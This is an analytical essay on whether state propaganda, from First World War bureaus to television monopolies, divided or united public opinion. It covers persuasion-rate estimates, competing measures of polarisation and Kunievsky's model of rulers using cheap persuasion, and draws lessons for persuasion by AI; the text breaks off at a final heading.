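# Does state propaganda divide or unite public opinion? The historical record as evidence about AI persuasion

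## How states came to run mass persuasion, and how its effects are measured

State persuasion is a government's organised effort to change what a population believes, feels or does, through media the government runs or controls. Examples include war posters, newsreels, state radio and television, and school textbooks that a ministry rewrites to teach a political line. Governments have practised it on a national scale for a little over a century. Economists and political scientists have had the tools to measure some of its effects for roughly the last twenty years.

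Some writers expect persuasion by advanced AI to split the public into distant camps, and others expect it to make opinion uniform. Both predictions concern the spread of opinion, meaning how far apart people's views are. Past state campaigns are the closest available test, because governments then also had a powerful new means of reaching everyone. The questions are whether those campaigns drove populations apart or drew them together, and how much of the answer applies to AI, which differs from radio in obvious ways.

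States usually combine persuasion with censorship and coercion, but it helps to treat the three separately. Censorship removes messages, for example by keeping a rival newspaper off the street or a foreign station off the air. Coercion uses threats, such as prison or a lost job, to change what people do, and can leave their opinions unchanged. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the field evidence by two economists, counts only messages as persuasion and so excludes payment and force.

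Real regimes mix persuasion with censorship and threats. A broadcasting monopoly, in which one body controls all or nearly all the radio or television that people can receive, both persuades and censors. If opinion shifts under a monopoly, the cause may be what it broadcast or what it kept people from hearing. Some propaganda also works as a threat. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted writing and propaganda techniques, draws on work by Carter and Carter to contrast two kinds of regime. In constrained autocracies, pro-government outlets resemble partisan papers in a democracy and mainly try to persuade. In totalitarian states, propaganda is often so intense and absurd that it mainly serves to display the state's power and discourage opposition. Citizens there who repeat an absurd slogan may be doing so out of fear, without believing it.

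### From war offices to television monopolies

Rulers tried to win over public opinion long before 1914, but governments first set up large national offices to do so during the First World War. Britain opened its War Propaganda Bureau in 1914, and the United States created its Committee on Public Information a week after declaring war in April 1917. These offices worked mainly through print, posters, film and public speakers.

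Radio let governments speak to people in their homes. Regular commercial broadcasts began in 1920, and by 1940 four out of five American homes had a receiver (Schmidt 2006, *Radio Reception and Theories of Society*). Most American stations were private, but in much of Europe the state owned or supervised the transmitters, so the Nazi government could take over a working national network in 1933.

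Television followed a similar course after 1945. Britain allowed a commercial rival to the BBC in 1955, France waited until the 1980s, and the communist states of Eastern Europe mostly kept their monopolies until those regimes fell. Until 1993, Indonesians outside the capital had only the government's station (Olken 2009, *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*). The BBC held a monopoly for decades without acting as the government's mouthpiece, so a study of a monopoly broadcaster has to establish what it aired rather than assume that it ran a propaganda campaign.

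### What scholars thought propaganda could do

After the war, many people believed that the war offices' propaganda had worked. Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist, published the first major academic study, *Propaganda Technique in the World War*, in 1927, and ranked propaganda among the most powerful instruments of the modern world. The journalist Walter Lippmann had argued five years earlier that citizens in a democracy must judge matters they have not experienced directly. As DellaVigna and Gentzkow summarize his argument, this leaves citizens largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. Later textbooks called this outlook the "magic bullet" theory, meaning that a message directly changes the beliefs of those who receive it. The label is something of a caricature, since Lasswell also wrote about the conditions that limit a propagandist. But nobody in the 1920s had measured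 much of propaganda's effect. Scientific opinion polling did not yet exist, so there was no baseline for judging a campaign.

In 1940, Paul Lazarsfeld, an Austrian-born sociologist at Columbia University, and his team interviewed the same residents of Erie County, Ohio, several times during the presidential campaign. A panel like this shows which individuals change their minds, while an ordinary poll shows only the net result. *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley 2023) recounts that few of the voters changed their minds and that conversion by the media was especially rare. Newspapers and radio mainly reinforced what people already believed. In this panel and a later one of the same design, the few people who switched had, if anything, less exposure to the campaign than those who didn't. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write that the resulting consensus, that mass communication had "minimal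 effects", was dominant for decades.

The Erie County result is weaker evidence about state persuasion than its fame suggests. The voters heard two opposing national campaigns, which can leave most people's views unchanged, whereas a government with a monopoly on the media faces no opposing campaign. Several of the study's generalisations also hold only for an era before television, when the vast majority of voters identified strongly with a party, as Maxwell McCombs points out in his foreword to *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* by Lowery and De Fleur (1983).

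As Pooley reconstructs his view, Lazarsfeld thought that mass media campaigns rarely work on their own, that face-to-face appeals work much better, and that the two together might succeed. His research interested propaganda planners. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation, which was funding it, circulated a private report that used early findings from Ohio as part of a search for "the means by which leadership can secure consent". Much of the "propaganda studies" done before the war was meant to help Americans resist manipulation, whereas the new field of "communication research", which grew up on war funding, was meant to make persuasion work.

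### How researchers isolate an effect

People who choose to watch a government channel may already have liked the government, so comparing them with non-viewers mixes the channel's influence with their earlier views.

One way around the problem is to choose at random which groups, such as army companies, see a film, and later give all of them the same questionnaire. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, the difference in their average answers estimates the film's effect. The US army ran experiments of this type during the Second World War. Such experiments measure only what one film adds to everything a captive audience has already heard. Testing a country's whole propaganda effort this way isn't feasible, because no government at war will stop its propaganda in half the country to create a control group.

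Natural experiments come closer to measuring the effects of whole campaigns. They compare people whose exposure differed for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Olken worked out a way to do this with television in Indonesia. He entered the location, height and power of the country's transmitters, along with elevation data, into an engineering model that predicts signal strength in each subdistrict. He then calculated the "free-space" signal, which is how strong the signal would be if nothing stood between transmitter and receiver. Stations build transmitters to serve cities, so places near one tend to be richer and better schooled. Distance from a transmitter affects both the predicted and free-space signals, but mountains affect only the predicted one. Subdistricts with the same free-space signal but different predicted signals therefore differ in reception largely because of terrain. Olken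 checked the predictions against reports from village heads and found that reception rose steeply with predicted strength for all eleven national channels. He used the method to study village life, where more channels went with less participation in local groups, but it suits the study of politics equally well.

The best-known political application concerns Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV was the only national channel independent of the government and reached about three-quarters of the population. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with and without NTV and found that its availability cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. As a placebo test, they checked whether the 1999 signal predicted votes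 in 1995, before NTV was widely available, as it should have if the hills coincided with older political differences. They found that it did not.

In Russia, access to a rival of state media varied from place to place, so the study measures state persuasion indirectly, through what happened where the rival was available. Studies based on signal coverage also compare places within one country, so they understate or miss any effect that state media have on the country as a whole, including on people out of range who hear the message from relatives.

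Where there is no broadcast signal to map, researchers can use differences in timing. China introduced a new high-school politics curriculum in different provinces in different years, and Cantoni and colleagues surveyed Peking University students who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared the change in attitudes from one entry cohort to the next in provinces that had switched with the change over the same years in provinces that had not. This comparison is valid only if attitudes in both sets of provinces would have followed the same trend without the new curriculum.

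### The persuasion rate

Raw effects from such studies are hard to compare because one channel may reach nearly everyone and another hardly anyone. Researchers therefore often convert them into a persuasion rate, which is the share of people persuaded among those who received the message and were not already convinced.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Two similar towns have 1,000 adults each, and a hill blocks the state channel in one of them. In that town 400 people support the government. In the other town half the adults watch the channel, and 460 people support the government. The raw effect is 60 people, or 6 percentage points. But the channel reached only 500 people, and if viewers resemble everyone else, 200 of those were supporters already. That leaves 300 whom the channel reached and still had to convince. It won over 60 of them, which makes a persuasion rate of 20 percent.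 In symbols, with *y* for the share who support the government and *e* for the share who watch:

persuasion rate = (*y* with signal − *y* without signal) ÷ (*e* with signal − *e* without signal) ÷ (1 − *y* with no message)

Converting changes in vote share into persuasion rates can make very different effects look similar. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that the arrival of Fox News on local cable moved the Republican vote by about 0.4 percentage points, while a free subscription to the *Washington Post* moved the Democratic vote in a Virginia election by 11.2 points, but the persuasion rates are much closer, at 11.6 and 20 percent. They conclude that partisan news coverage fairly consistently persuades 10 to 20 percent of its open-minded audience. By contrast, about 140 mostly co-partisan adverts on Facebook or Instagram produced negligible changes in attitudes during the 2020 US campaign,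 according to the summary in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025). That paper's own experiment, with roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators spread over five months, found larger shifts in party preference than most well-studied campaign methods produce.

All these American figures come from settings where rival messages compete. They give a sense of scale, but they should not be used as estimates of the effect of a state that monopolizes broadcasting.

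The rate also depends heavily on the assumption that viewers resemble everyone else. If all 500 viewers in the invented town started out unconvinced, the channel won over 60 of 500, or 12 percent. If all 400 existing supporters were watching, it won over 60 of the other 100 viewers, or 60 percent. The formula gives 20 percent in both cases. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) proves more generally that the usual measure does not give the persuasion rate of any actual population except under special assumptions, and that the common approximation to it can exceed 100 percent. The abstract of the published version adds that the usual measure "often overstates" the true causal rate.

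Jun and Lee address this by reporting a range. According to their formulas, if everyone in the invented town had watched, the channel would have won over between 10 and 93 percent of the unconvinced. The range is so wide because the totals contain no information about how the people who didn't watch would have reacted. A published persuasion rate is best read with that uncertainty in mind.

### Why an average does not reveal the spread

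The persuasion rate also assumes that nobody moves away from the message, which economists call "no backlash". This assumption matters more for the question of division, because it rules out one of the main ways a campaign could divide the public. Suppose the state channel won over 90 of its 300 unconvinced viewers but turned 30 of the 200 who had supported the government against it. The town would still end with 460 supporters, and the formula would still give 20 percent. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) shows that once backlash is possible, a figure of this kind is only a lower bound on the share won over, which here is actually 30 percent. The figure also leaves out the 30 people who turned against the government.

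The same difficulty arises when researchers measure opinion on a scale. Suppose critics of the government rate it 3 out of 10, an equal number of supporters rate it 7, and a broadcast raises the average by one point.

| What happens | Critics | Supporters | Average | Distance between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the broadcast | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Both camps rise by 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the critics move | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
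| Supporters rise by 3, critics fall by 1 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

A study that reports only the average effect would show the same one-point increase whether opinions all shifted equally, converged or diverged.

Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that the parallel shift is typical, with everyone who receives persuasive information updating in the same direction by about the same amount. If that held for state campaigns, they would move whole populations and leave the gaps between camps intact. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that NTV had its largest effect on Russians with little political knowledge and few other sources of news, so people there did not all move equally. Most of the Erie County voters ended the campaign more convinced of the views they had started with, which suggests that the gap widened, though they had two campaigns to choose from. *The Table of Media Bias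 Elements* likewise summarises research in which slanted media are better at intensifying existing attitudes than at changing minds, with the qualification that autocratic monopolies may be better placed to change them. To tell a parallel shift from a widening gap, a researcher needs to know people's views before they received the message, which a town's election totals do not show.

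## What it means for opinion to polarise or consolidate

Researchers who know everyone's opinion before and after a broadcast can still disagree about whether it polarised them, because the word covers several different changes. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, list nine senses of the word and write that, for any two, it is possible to construct a population in which one rises while the other stays the same or falls. Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*, point out that some social psychologists have used the word in another, older sense, in which a discussion group "polarises" when its members all shift towards the same extreme. That shift may leave them closer together than before.

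Polarisation here means a rise in the spread of opinion or in the distance between camps. Consolidation means a fall in the spread as more people come to hold the same view. Both words describe change over time, so a country with an old and stable division isn't polarising. Whether a campaign counts as polarising or consolidating can depend on how we measure spread and distance.

### Questions with two answers

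The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether to go to war. If *p* is the share of people who say yes, then

disagreement index = *p*(1 − *p*)

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) argues that cheaper persuasion can give rulers a reason to divide the public. It measures polarisation by multiplying the share of people on one side of an issue by the share on the other. The result is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. Doubling it gives the chance that two people picked at random disagree.

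Suppose a government campaigns for a war that 30 percent of the public supports. As support rises to 50 percent and then to 80 percent, the index rises from 0.21 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.16. The campaign wins people over throughout, but a researcher would report polarisation if the second survey came when support was at 50 percent, and consolidation if it came at 80 percent. If support had stopped at 70 percent, the index would have returned to 0.21, even though support had risen by 40 percentage points.

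A yes-or-no question also leaves out how strongly people hold their views. Koudenburg and colleagues report the criticism that such questions overstate polarisation because they force people with mild or mixed opinions to take a side. Votes are also yes-or-no data, and many studies of state media have no other measure of opinion.

### Opinions on a scale

If people place themselves on a scale, the usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. With *x* for each person's position, *m* for the mean and *N* for the number of people:

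variance = Σ(*x* − *m*)² ÷ *N*

Suppose four people are at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The mean is 5, the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is 5. A broadcast then moves everyone up by 2, to 4, 6, 8 and 10. This is a parallel shift, the pattern that Coppock considers typical of persuasion. The variance is still 5. But if a score above 5 counts as support, the share of supporters has risen from half to three quarters, because one person moved from 4 to 6, and the disagreement index has fallen from 0.25 to 0.19. The broadcast has therefore consolidated opinion on the yes-or-no question without changing the spread of views.

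Suppose instead that the four people move to 1, 3, 7 and 9. The mean is still 5 and half of them are still above it, but the variance doubles to 10.

Variance can mislead after a successful campaign because answers can't go past the end of the scale. If a second broadcast pushes the four people at 4, 6, 8 and 10 up by another 2, the person at 10 is already at the maximum. The group ends at 6, 8, 10 and 10, and the variance drops from 5 to 2.75. Opinion may really have converged, or the fourth person's view may have hardened in a way the scale couldn't record. Koudenburg and colleagues also note that when most people are near one end of a scale, the few at the other end contribute heavily to the measured spread. After a one-sided campaign, the variance may therefore depend largely on a handful of holdouts.

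Surveys have found opinion becoming both more and less spread out. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, tracked two decades of American opinion. Between 1977 and 1994, the variance of answers about abortion rose from 5.19 to 5.96, while the variance of answers about women's role in the family fell slightly, from 6.28 to 6.12, as opinion on that issue became more liberal.

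### Two peaks

Many people picture a polarised society as two camps with an empty middle, and a large variance doesn't guarantee that. Opinion could be spread evenly along the whole scale. DiMaggio and colleagues therefore add a measure of shape called kurtosis:

kurtosis = [Σ(*x* − *m*)⁴ ÷ *N*] ÷ variance² − 3

Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and positive for a sharp peak. It falls as the distribution flattens and reaches −2 when half the people are at one point and half at another. Lower kurtosis therefore means more polarisation in this sense. For the four people at 2, 4, 6 and 8, kurtosis is −1.36, and it falls to −1.64 when they move to 1, 3, 7 and 9.

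The distance between the peaks has no effect on kurtosis. Koudenburg and colleagues give the example of a five-point scale on which half the population strongly disagrees and the other half is neutral. The kurtosis is −2, and it would still be −2 if the neutral half strongly agreed instead, but the variance would rise from 1 to 4.

The spread and shape of opinion can also indicate opposite trends in practice. DiMaggio and colleagues found that the variance of American voters' answers on a broad scale of social attitudes fell over the period they studied, which indicates consolidation. The distribution also became slightly flatter, and this lower kurtosis indicates modest polarisation.

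Another common test for two peaks is Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which combines kurtosis with skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025), a comparison of measures on artificial data, found that this coefficient often classes lopsided opinion with a single peak as strongly two-peaked. This is a serious flaw for research on propaganda, because a campaign that wins over most of the public leaves this kind of distribution, with one large peak and a tail of people who resisted.

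### The distance between groups

Everything so far treats the population as a single group. Often the question is whether particular groups, such as two parties or two regions, are moving apart. The simplest measure of this is the distance between their average opinions.

The distance between group averages depends on who belongs to which group. If the people at 2 and 4 live in the north and those at 6 and 8 in the south, the regional averages are 3 and 7, a distance of 4. If those at 2 and 8 live in the north and those at 4 and 6 in the south, both averages are 5 and the distance is zero. The overall variance is 5 either way. For equal-sized regions, it is the sum of the average variance within regions and the variance between their averages. These are 1 and 4 in the first grouping, and 5 and 0 in the second.

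DiMaggio and colleagues argue that polarisation between two groups is likely to cause conflict only if their average opinions are far apart and each group largely agrees within itself. They reason that a group that disagrees internally finds it hard to act as a bloc.

Their paper uses "consolidation" in a different sense from this report, which could mislead anyone comparing sources. Here the word means a fall in the spread of opinion. Their "consolidation principle" concerns how closely opinion aligns with social groups such as races, regions or religions, and they count closer alignment as a form of *polarisation*.

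They treat the alignment of opinions across issues separately. If everyone took an extreme position on every issue but flipped a coin each time to choose which extreme, each issue alone would look maximally polarised. Yet there would be no camps, because two people who disagreed about abortion would be as likely as not to agree about taxes. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, argue that the change in the United States was in alignment. Americans' answers to single questions had become no more variable over two or three decades, but the electorate had become more partisan.

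### The Esteban and Ray measure

In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a single number that combines the size of camps with the distance between them. They reasoned that people feel more antagonism towards others the further apart their positions are, and also the more people share their own position. Leaving out a scaling constant, with *s* for the share of the population at each position:

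ER = Σ *s*ᵢ^(1+α) × *s*ⱼ × |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|, added up over all pairs of positions

The parameter α sets how much the size of a person's own camp matters. Esteban and Ray allow values above zero and up to about 1.6. If α were 0, the formula would give the average distance between two people picked at random, a simple measure of spread that the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) also discusses. With two camps and α = 1, the formula gives the disagreement index multiplied by the distance between the camps.

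The Esteban and Ray measure can rise while variance falls if people cluster. Suppose the four people at 2, 4, 6 and 8 move to 3, 3, 7 and 7. Each has moved towards a neighbour, and the variance falls from 5 to 4. But they now form two groups whose members hold identical positions, so with α = 1 the measure rises from 0.63 to 1. It rises for any α above about 0.32 and falls for any α below that.

| Positions | Average | Disagreement index (support = above 5) | Variance | Kurtosis | Distance between lower and upper pair | Esteban–Ray, α = 1 |
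|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 0.25 | 5 | −1.36 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 0.19 | 5 | −1.36 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 1, 3, 7, 9 | 5 | 0.25 | 10 | −1.64 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 3, 3, 7, 7 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 | −2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |

The measure can fall when most people would say that polarisation has risen. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, consider a society of three equal groups, left, centre and right, in which the centre splits and its members move almost all the way to the two ends. For α of 0.3 or more the measure falls, because the formula treats the people who moved as small separate groups rather than as members of the groups they have nearly joined. If they moved the rest of the way, the measure would jump. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that squaring the distances removes the problem in this case.

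Such disagreements between measures are common. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on every possible distribution of 100 people over a five-point scale, about 2.3 million cases if mirror images are counted once. With α set to 1.6, the Esteban and Ray measure had a rank correlation below 0.4 with most of the others. Ignoring ties, this means that it and each of those measures ranked two populations in the same order less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

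Koudenburg and colleagues asked sixty researchers who study polarisation to score how polarised 15 invented distributions were, from 0 to 100. Aranda and colleagues later checked how well each measure reproduced the experts' ranking. The Esteban and Ray measure had a rank correlation of about 0.89 when α, its weight on camp size, was 0.8, but only 0.52 when α was 1.6. Aranda and colleagues' own measure, which calculates the least effort needed to bring everyone to one position, also reached 0.89. This supports measures that reward both clustering and distance, as long as the weight on camp size is moderate. But the instructions had told the experts that unanimity at an extreme scores 0 and an even split between the extremes scores 100, so their answers can't show whether that is the right idea of polarisation.

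### Disliking the other camp

Affective polarisation is dislike of the other camp, whatever the two camps think about policy. Survey researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group. A common measure subtracts the rating people give the rival camp from the rating they give their own. If each side rates itself 70 and the other 50, the gap is 20. If a campaign then persuades each side that the other side are traitors, the ratings might become 80 and 20, a gap of 60. If nobody changed their mind about taxes or war, every measure in the table above would stay the same.

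Researchers therefore have to collect this information separately. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff 2025) estimates ideological and affective polarisation separately for 92 countries over 49 years. Such data mostly don't exist for older campaigns, so a finding that wartime opinion converged on policy usually doesn't show whether citizens came to like each other more.

### A public united against a minority

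In a hypothetical country of 100 people, 5 belong to a minority. The government proposes a law that would strip the minority of its rights. At first 57 of the other 95 people support the law, and after a campaign all 95 do. The 5 minority members oppose it throughout.

The disagreement index falls from 0.25 to 0.05, so this is a drastic consolidation. Kurtosis rises from about −1.9 to +15, which normally indicates strong consensus. But Sarle's coefficient stays at its maximum, since there are still exactly two positions. The distance between the groups also grows, because support rises from 60 to 100 percent among the majority and stays at zero among the minority.

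Bramson and colleagues include balance between camps among their nine senses of polarisation, because a society with one dominant group and a few outliers seems less polarised than one with evenly matched rivals. *SimPol* (2026), a simulation of political beliefs in European countries, also separates the distance between groups from the balance of their sizes. Balance seems the right measure for someone who wants to know whether the government faces a divided electorate, but it is nearly useless to the minority, who are threatened by the distance between the groups and the hostility of the majority. Both can grow while national disagreement disappears. When that happens, opinion has consolidated across the population while the majority and the minority have moved further apart, and a study that reported only the consolidation would be correct but badly misleading.

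### Regions that each agree, in different directions

Suppose a country has two equal regions, each split evenly on some question. Ten years later, 90 percent of the north says yes and 90 percent of the south says no. Nationally, support is still 50 percent and the index is still 0.25. But the index within each region has dropped from 0.25 to 0.09, and the gap between the regions has grown from zero to 80 percentage points. Someone who studied either region alone would report consolidation, someone who looked at national totals would report no change, and someone who compared the regions would report extreme polarisation.

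People in this country also meet fewer neighbours who disagree with them. This is segregation, which is distinct from the spread of opinion. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language models, measures the two separately and finds that they can move in opposite directions. When nearly everyone in a population agrees, almost everyone's contacts are like-minded however people mix, so a measure of segregation is hard to interpret without the variance of opinion.

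This case can arise in practice because broadcast signals often cover only part of a country. Suppose a state channel reaches half the population and raises support there from 50 to 80 percent, while support in the other half stays at 50. The national index falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23, and a 30-point gap opens between the regions. In a natural experiment, researchers use that gap to detect the channel's influence. But opinion within the channel's audience has converged, so the gap is not evidence that the channel divides the people who hear it.

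### What "reliably" requires

The interesting claim is that persuasion reliably polarises opinion or reliably consolidates it. The claim that it can do either is weak, since the campaign that raised support from 30 to 80 percent did both.

Anyone who makes that claim needs to name the measure before looking at the results. If a researcher computed six unrelated measures, each with a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, at least one would give a false alarm 47 percent of the time. Real measures overlap, so the risk is probably lower, but it doesn't vanish. DiMaggio and colleagues would say without qualification that polarisation has increased only if four conditions are met: opinions become more dispersed, their distribution becomes flatter or more two-peaked, they become more closely tied to each other, and they become more closely tied to social identities. Of the American attitudes they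 examined, only those on abortion met even the first three conditions.

A claim that propaganda united or divided opinion also has to be about the campaign's own effect. Especially in wartime, opinion may converge because of enemy bombing rather than government propaganda.

On the disagreement index, successful persuasion can either polarise or consolidate opinion. A campaign that starts with at least half the public and gains more will lower the index, while one that starts at 10 percent and stalls at 40 will raise it. A prediction in either direction therefore needs a further premise about where support usually begins and where campaigns usually stop. Variance and the distance between groups don't follow this arithmetic, so predictions about them need a premise about who moves, and in particular whether people who start out hostile to the message move towards it, stay put or move further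 away.

Propaganda has a reliable effect only if most well-measured campaigns of the stated kind, though not necessarily all, shift the stated measure in the same direction. The shift must also last long enough to show that it isn't just a temporary stage before opinion moves elsewhere. If campaigns split about evenly, the most anyone could defend is a conditional claim that specifies in advance which kinds of campaign and audience will produce which result.

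## The argument that cheaper persuasion gives rulers a reason to divide the public

A model published in December 2025 by Nadav Kunievsky, of the University of Chicago's Knowledge Lab, gives a reason to expect rulers' campaigns to stop near an even split. In the model, rulers want an evenly split public because it costs little to swing when their plans change, and cheaper persuasion lets them afford to create one. They get no benefit from hatred or confusion as such.

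### The premises

In each period of the model, the ruler (Kunievsky writes "elite") faces two possible policies, such as raising or cutting military spending, and prefers one of them. The model is the same whether the ruler is a public-spirited government or a corrupt clique.

The ruler can carry out a policy only if a majority supports it. If support is exactly 50 percent, the ruler can choose either policy, because it would then have to sway only a tiny number of people. The ruler's preference can change from one period to the next. It learns at the start of each period which policy it wants, but knows only the odds of what it will want in later periods.

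The ruler's cost of moving opinion rises faster than the size of the shift, so a shift of ten points costs more than twice as much as a shift of five. The cost depends only on the size of the shift, so moving support from 95 to 80 percent costs the same as moving it from 65 to 50.

Finally, the argument assumes that persuasion always works, so a ruler who pays for it can move support to any exact level from 0 to 100 percent, where it stays until someone moves it again.

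In the model, AI mainly lowers the cost of persuasion. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that nothing in the argument is specific to AI. That is largely true. Kunievsky counts schooling and mass media among the older tools of persuasion and holds that the incentive to polarise has always existed. If so, radio should have strengthened that incentive too, which makes the argument easier to test because there is a record of what governments tried to do with radio.

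### One ruler

Suppose that getting its preferred policy is worth 1 to the ruler in each period, and that

cost = *k* × (distance moved)²

where 15 percentage points count as 0.15. A lower *k* means cheaper persuasion. Since a ruler won't pay more than 1 to win a policy worth 1, the furthest it would move opinion for the sake of a single period is 1/√*k*. This distance, the ruler's reach, is 10 points when *k* is 100, 20 points when *k* is 25 and 50 points when *k* is 4.

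The last period is the easiest to solve because the ruler has no future to consider. If a majority already supports its policy, it does nothing. Otherwise, it either gives up or raises support to exactly 50 percent, because going further would cost more and gain nothing. Suppose support is 35 percent. With *k* at 100, closing the 15-point gap would cost 100 × 0.15² = 2.25, more than the policy is worth, so the ruler gives up. With *k* at 25, it would cost 0.56, so the ruler raises support to 50 percent for a net gain of 0.44.

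One period earlier, the ruler also has to think about what it may want next. Suppose that 60 percent of the public supports the policy it wants now, that there is a 0.3 chance it will want the opposite next time, and that it values next period's gains and costs at 0.9 of today's. A short-sighted ruler would leave opinion alone. But if its preference did change, it would have to pull support down by ten points in one go. It can do part of that work now. With *q* for the level of support it chooses today, its expected bill is

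*k*(0.60 − *q*)² + 0.9 × 0.3 × *k*(*q* − 0.50)²

The expected cost is lowest when *q* is about 0.579. At *k* = 25, moving support from 60 to 57.9 percent cuts the expected cost from 0.068 to 0.053. The ruler pays to make a policy it currently favours less popular in case it later changes its position. This precaution is worthwhile because shifting opinion in two small steps costs less than shifting it the same distance in one.

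This reasoning also explains why a lone ruler never moves support away from an even split. The ruler already has a majority, so the move would bring no benefit, and it would cost money now and make a later change of course more expensive. Kunievsky proves that every optimal move either brings support closer to 50 percent or leaves it where it is, even when the game has no last period. With *k* at 25 and the other numbers unchanged, a ruler who inherits 90 percent support does nothing, because reducing so large a majority would cost too much. With *k* at 4, the same ruler lowers support to about 81.5 percent, and the disagreement index rises from 0.09 to 0.15.

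In that sense, cheaper persuasion leads to division, but it doesn't always make the ruler move further. Starting from 60 percent, the target is 57.9 whether *k* is 25 or 4, because a lower *k* reduces today's cost and the expected future cost in the same proportion. Kunievsky's general proof that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift compares rulers who face different costs today but put the same value on future support. It therefore leaves out how cheap persuasion tomorrow makes insurance less necessary today. The computer solutions for a long horizon include this effect, and cheaper persuasion still leads the ruler to intervene from a much wider range of starting points and to reach an even split sooner.

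AI might also help rulers predict what they will want, which would change how useful it is to insure against a change of plan. If the chance of such a change were 0.05 instead of 0.3, the ruler starting from 60 percent support would lower it only to 59.6 percent. But a ruler who temporarily wants the less likely policy has more reason to keep support near the middle, because they expect to reverse course soon.

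### Two rulers who take turns

Kunievsky then adds a rival ruler who alternates in power with the first, faces the same persuasion costs and always wants the opposite policy. An even split now has a serious drawback for whoever holds office, because the next ruler can win a majority at almost no cost.

The ruler in office can protect its policy by moving support so far from 50 percent that the rival would have to spend the policy's full worth to move it back. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks". They lie one reach above and below an even split, at 70 and 30 percent if *k* is 25. A semi-lock helps the ruler only if the ruler still wants the same policy next period. If its preference has changed, so has the rival's, and the rival gets the policy it now wants without spending anything on persuasion.

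Suppose a ruler starts with 65 percent support for the policy it wants and has a 0.7 chance of wanting the same policy next period, when the rival takes over. It again values the future at 0.9. Kunievsky shows that the ruler's best choice must be to stay at 65, move to 50, or move to one of the two locks. Each option is worth the value of today's policy, minus the cost of moving, plus 0.9 times the chance of getting the preferred policy next period. A locked majority is therefore worth an extra 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

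| *k* | Upper lock | Value of staying at 65 | Value of moving to 50 | Value of moving to the upper lock | Best target | Disagreement index at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1.63 | −1.25 | 1.38 | 65 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.57 | 70 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.14 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 1.00 | 0.93 | – | 65 | 0.23 |

The lower lock is never worth it here, because it means giving up today's policy and paying for a long move as well.

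At *k* = 100, the ruler's 65 percent majority is already beyond the rival's reach, so the ruler leaves it alone. At *k* = 25, the rival could afford to undo that majority, so the ruler adds five points. At *k* = 4, the rival could undo almost any majority, and only unanimous support is safe. Over this range, cheaper persuasion makes the ruler unite the public. At *k* = 3, the rival can shift support by 58 points, so no majority is safe and the ruler stops trying to build one. There is a 0.7 chance that the rival will want the other policy, in which case it will cut support from 65 to 50 percent at a cost of only 0.07.

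The unanimity at *k* = 4 depends on a tie. The rival would be paying exactly 1 for something worth 1, and the model assumes that it wouldn't. At *k* = 25, a ruler could break the tie by going slightly past 70 percent, but at *k* = 4 the ruler is already at 100 percent. The problem disappears if *k* is slightly higher, since at *k* = 4.1 the lock is at 99.4 percent, which leaves room to go past it.

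Kunievsky also solved a 600-period version by computer. In this version, opinion can become cohesive and stay that way when persuasion is expensive, but it converges on an even split when persuasion is very cheap, because no ruler can deter the next one. With rivals, the model's prediction therefore depends on how cheap persuasion becomes. Anyone who applies the model to AI has to specify that and say whether rival senders will also have cheap persuasion.

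### What kind of division the ruler wants

In the model, a public is evenly split when half the people support a policy. Such a public might consist of two hostile camps or of people who barely care. If people with weak opinions are easier to persuade, a ruler who wants flexibility should prefer the second kind. On a scale of opinion, that public would cluster around the middle, with low variance and no distance between camps. Kunievsky acknowledges other concepts of polarisation, including dislike between groups, and presents the choice of measure as a matter of convenience. But this choice means that the argument gives rulers no reason to make citizens hate each other.

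The even split also comes from the assumption that a ruler needs the support of 50 percent of the population. If a policy needed 80 percent of the population to comply, then by the same reasoning support would move towards 80 percent, where the disagreement index is 0.16.

A ruler can also keep its options open by building loyalty to itself. If 95 percent of the public will support whatever the leader decides, the leader can change course without having to persuade anyone. Hitler's government signed a pact with the Soviet Union in 1939, after years of anti-communist propaganda, and invaded it in 1941. Neither decision required an evenly divided public beforehand. This option is missing from the model because people in it support only policies, not leaders.

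### Rulers who wanted everyone

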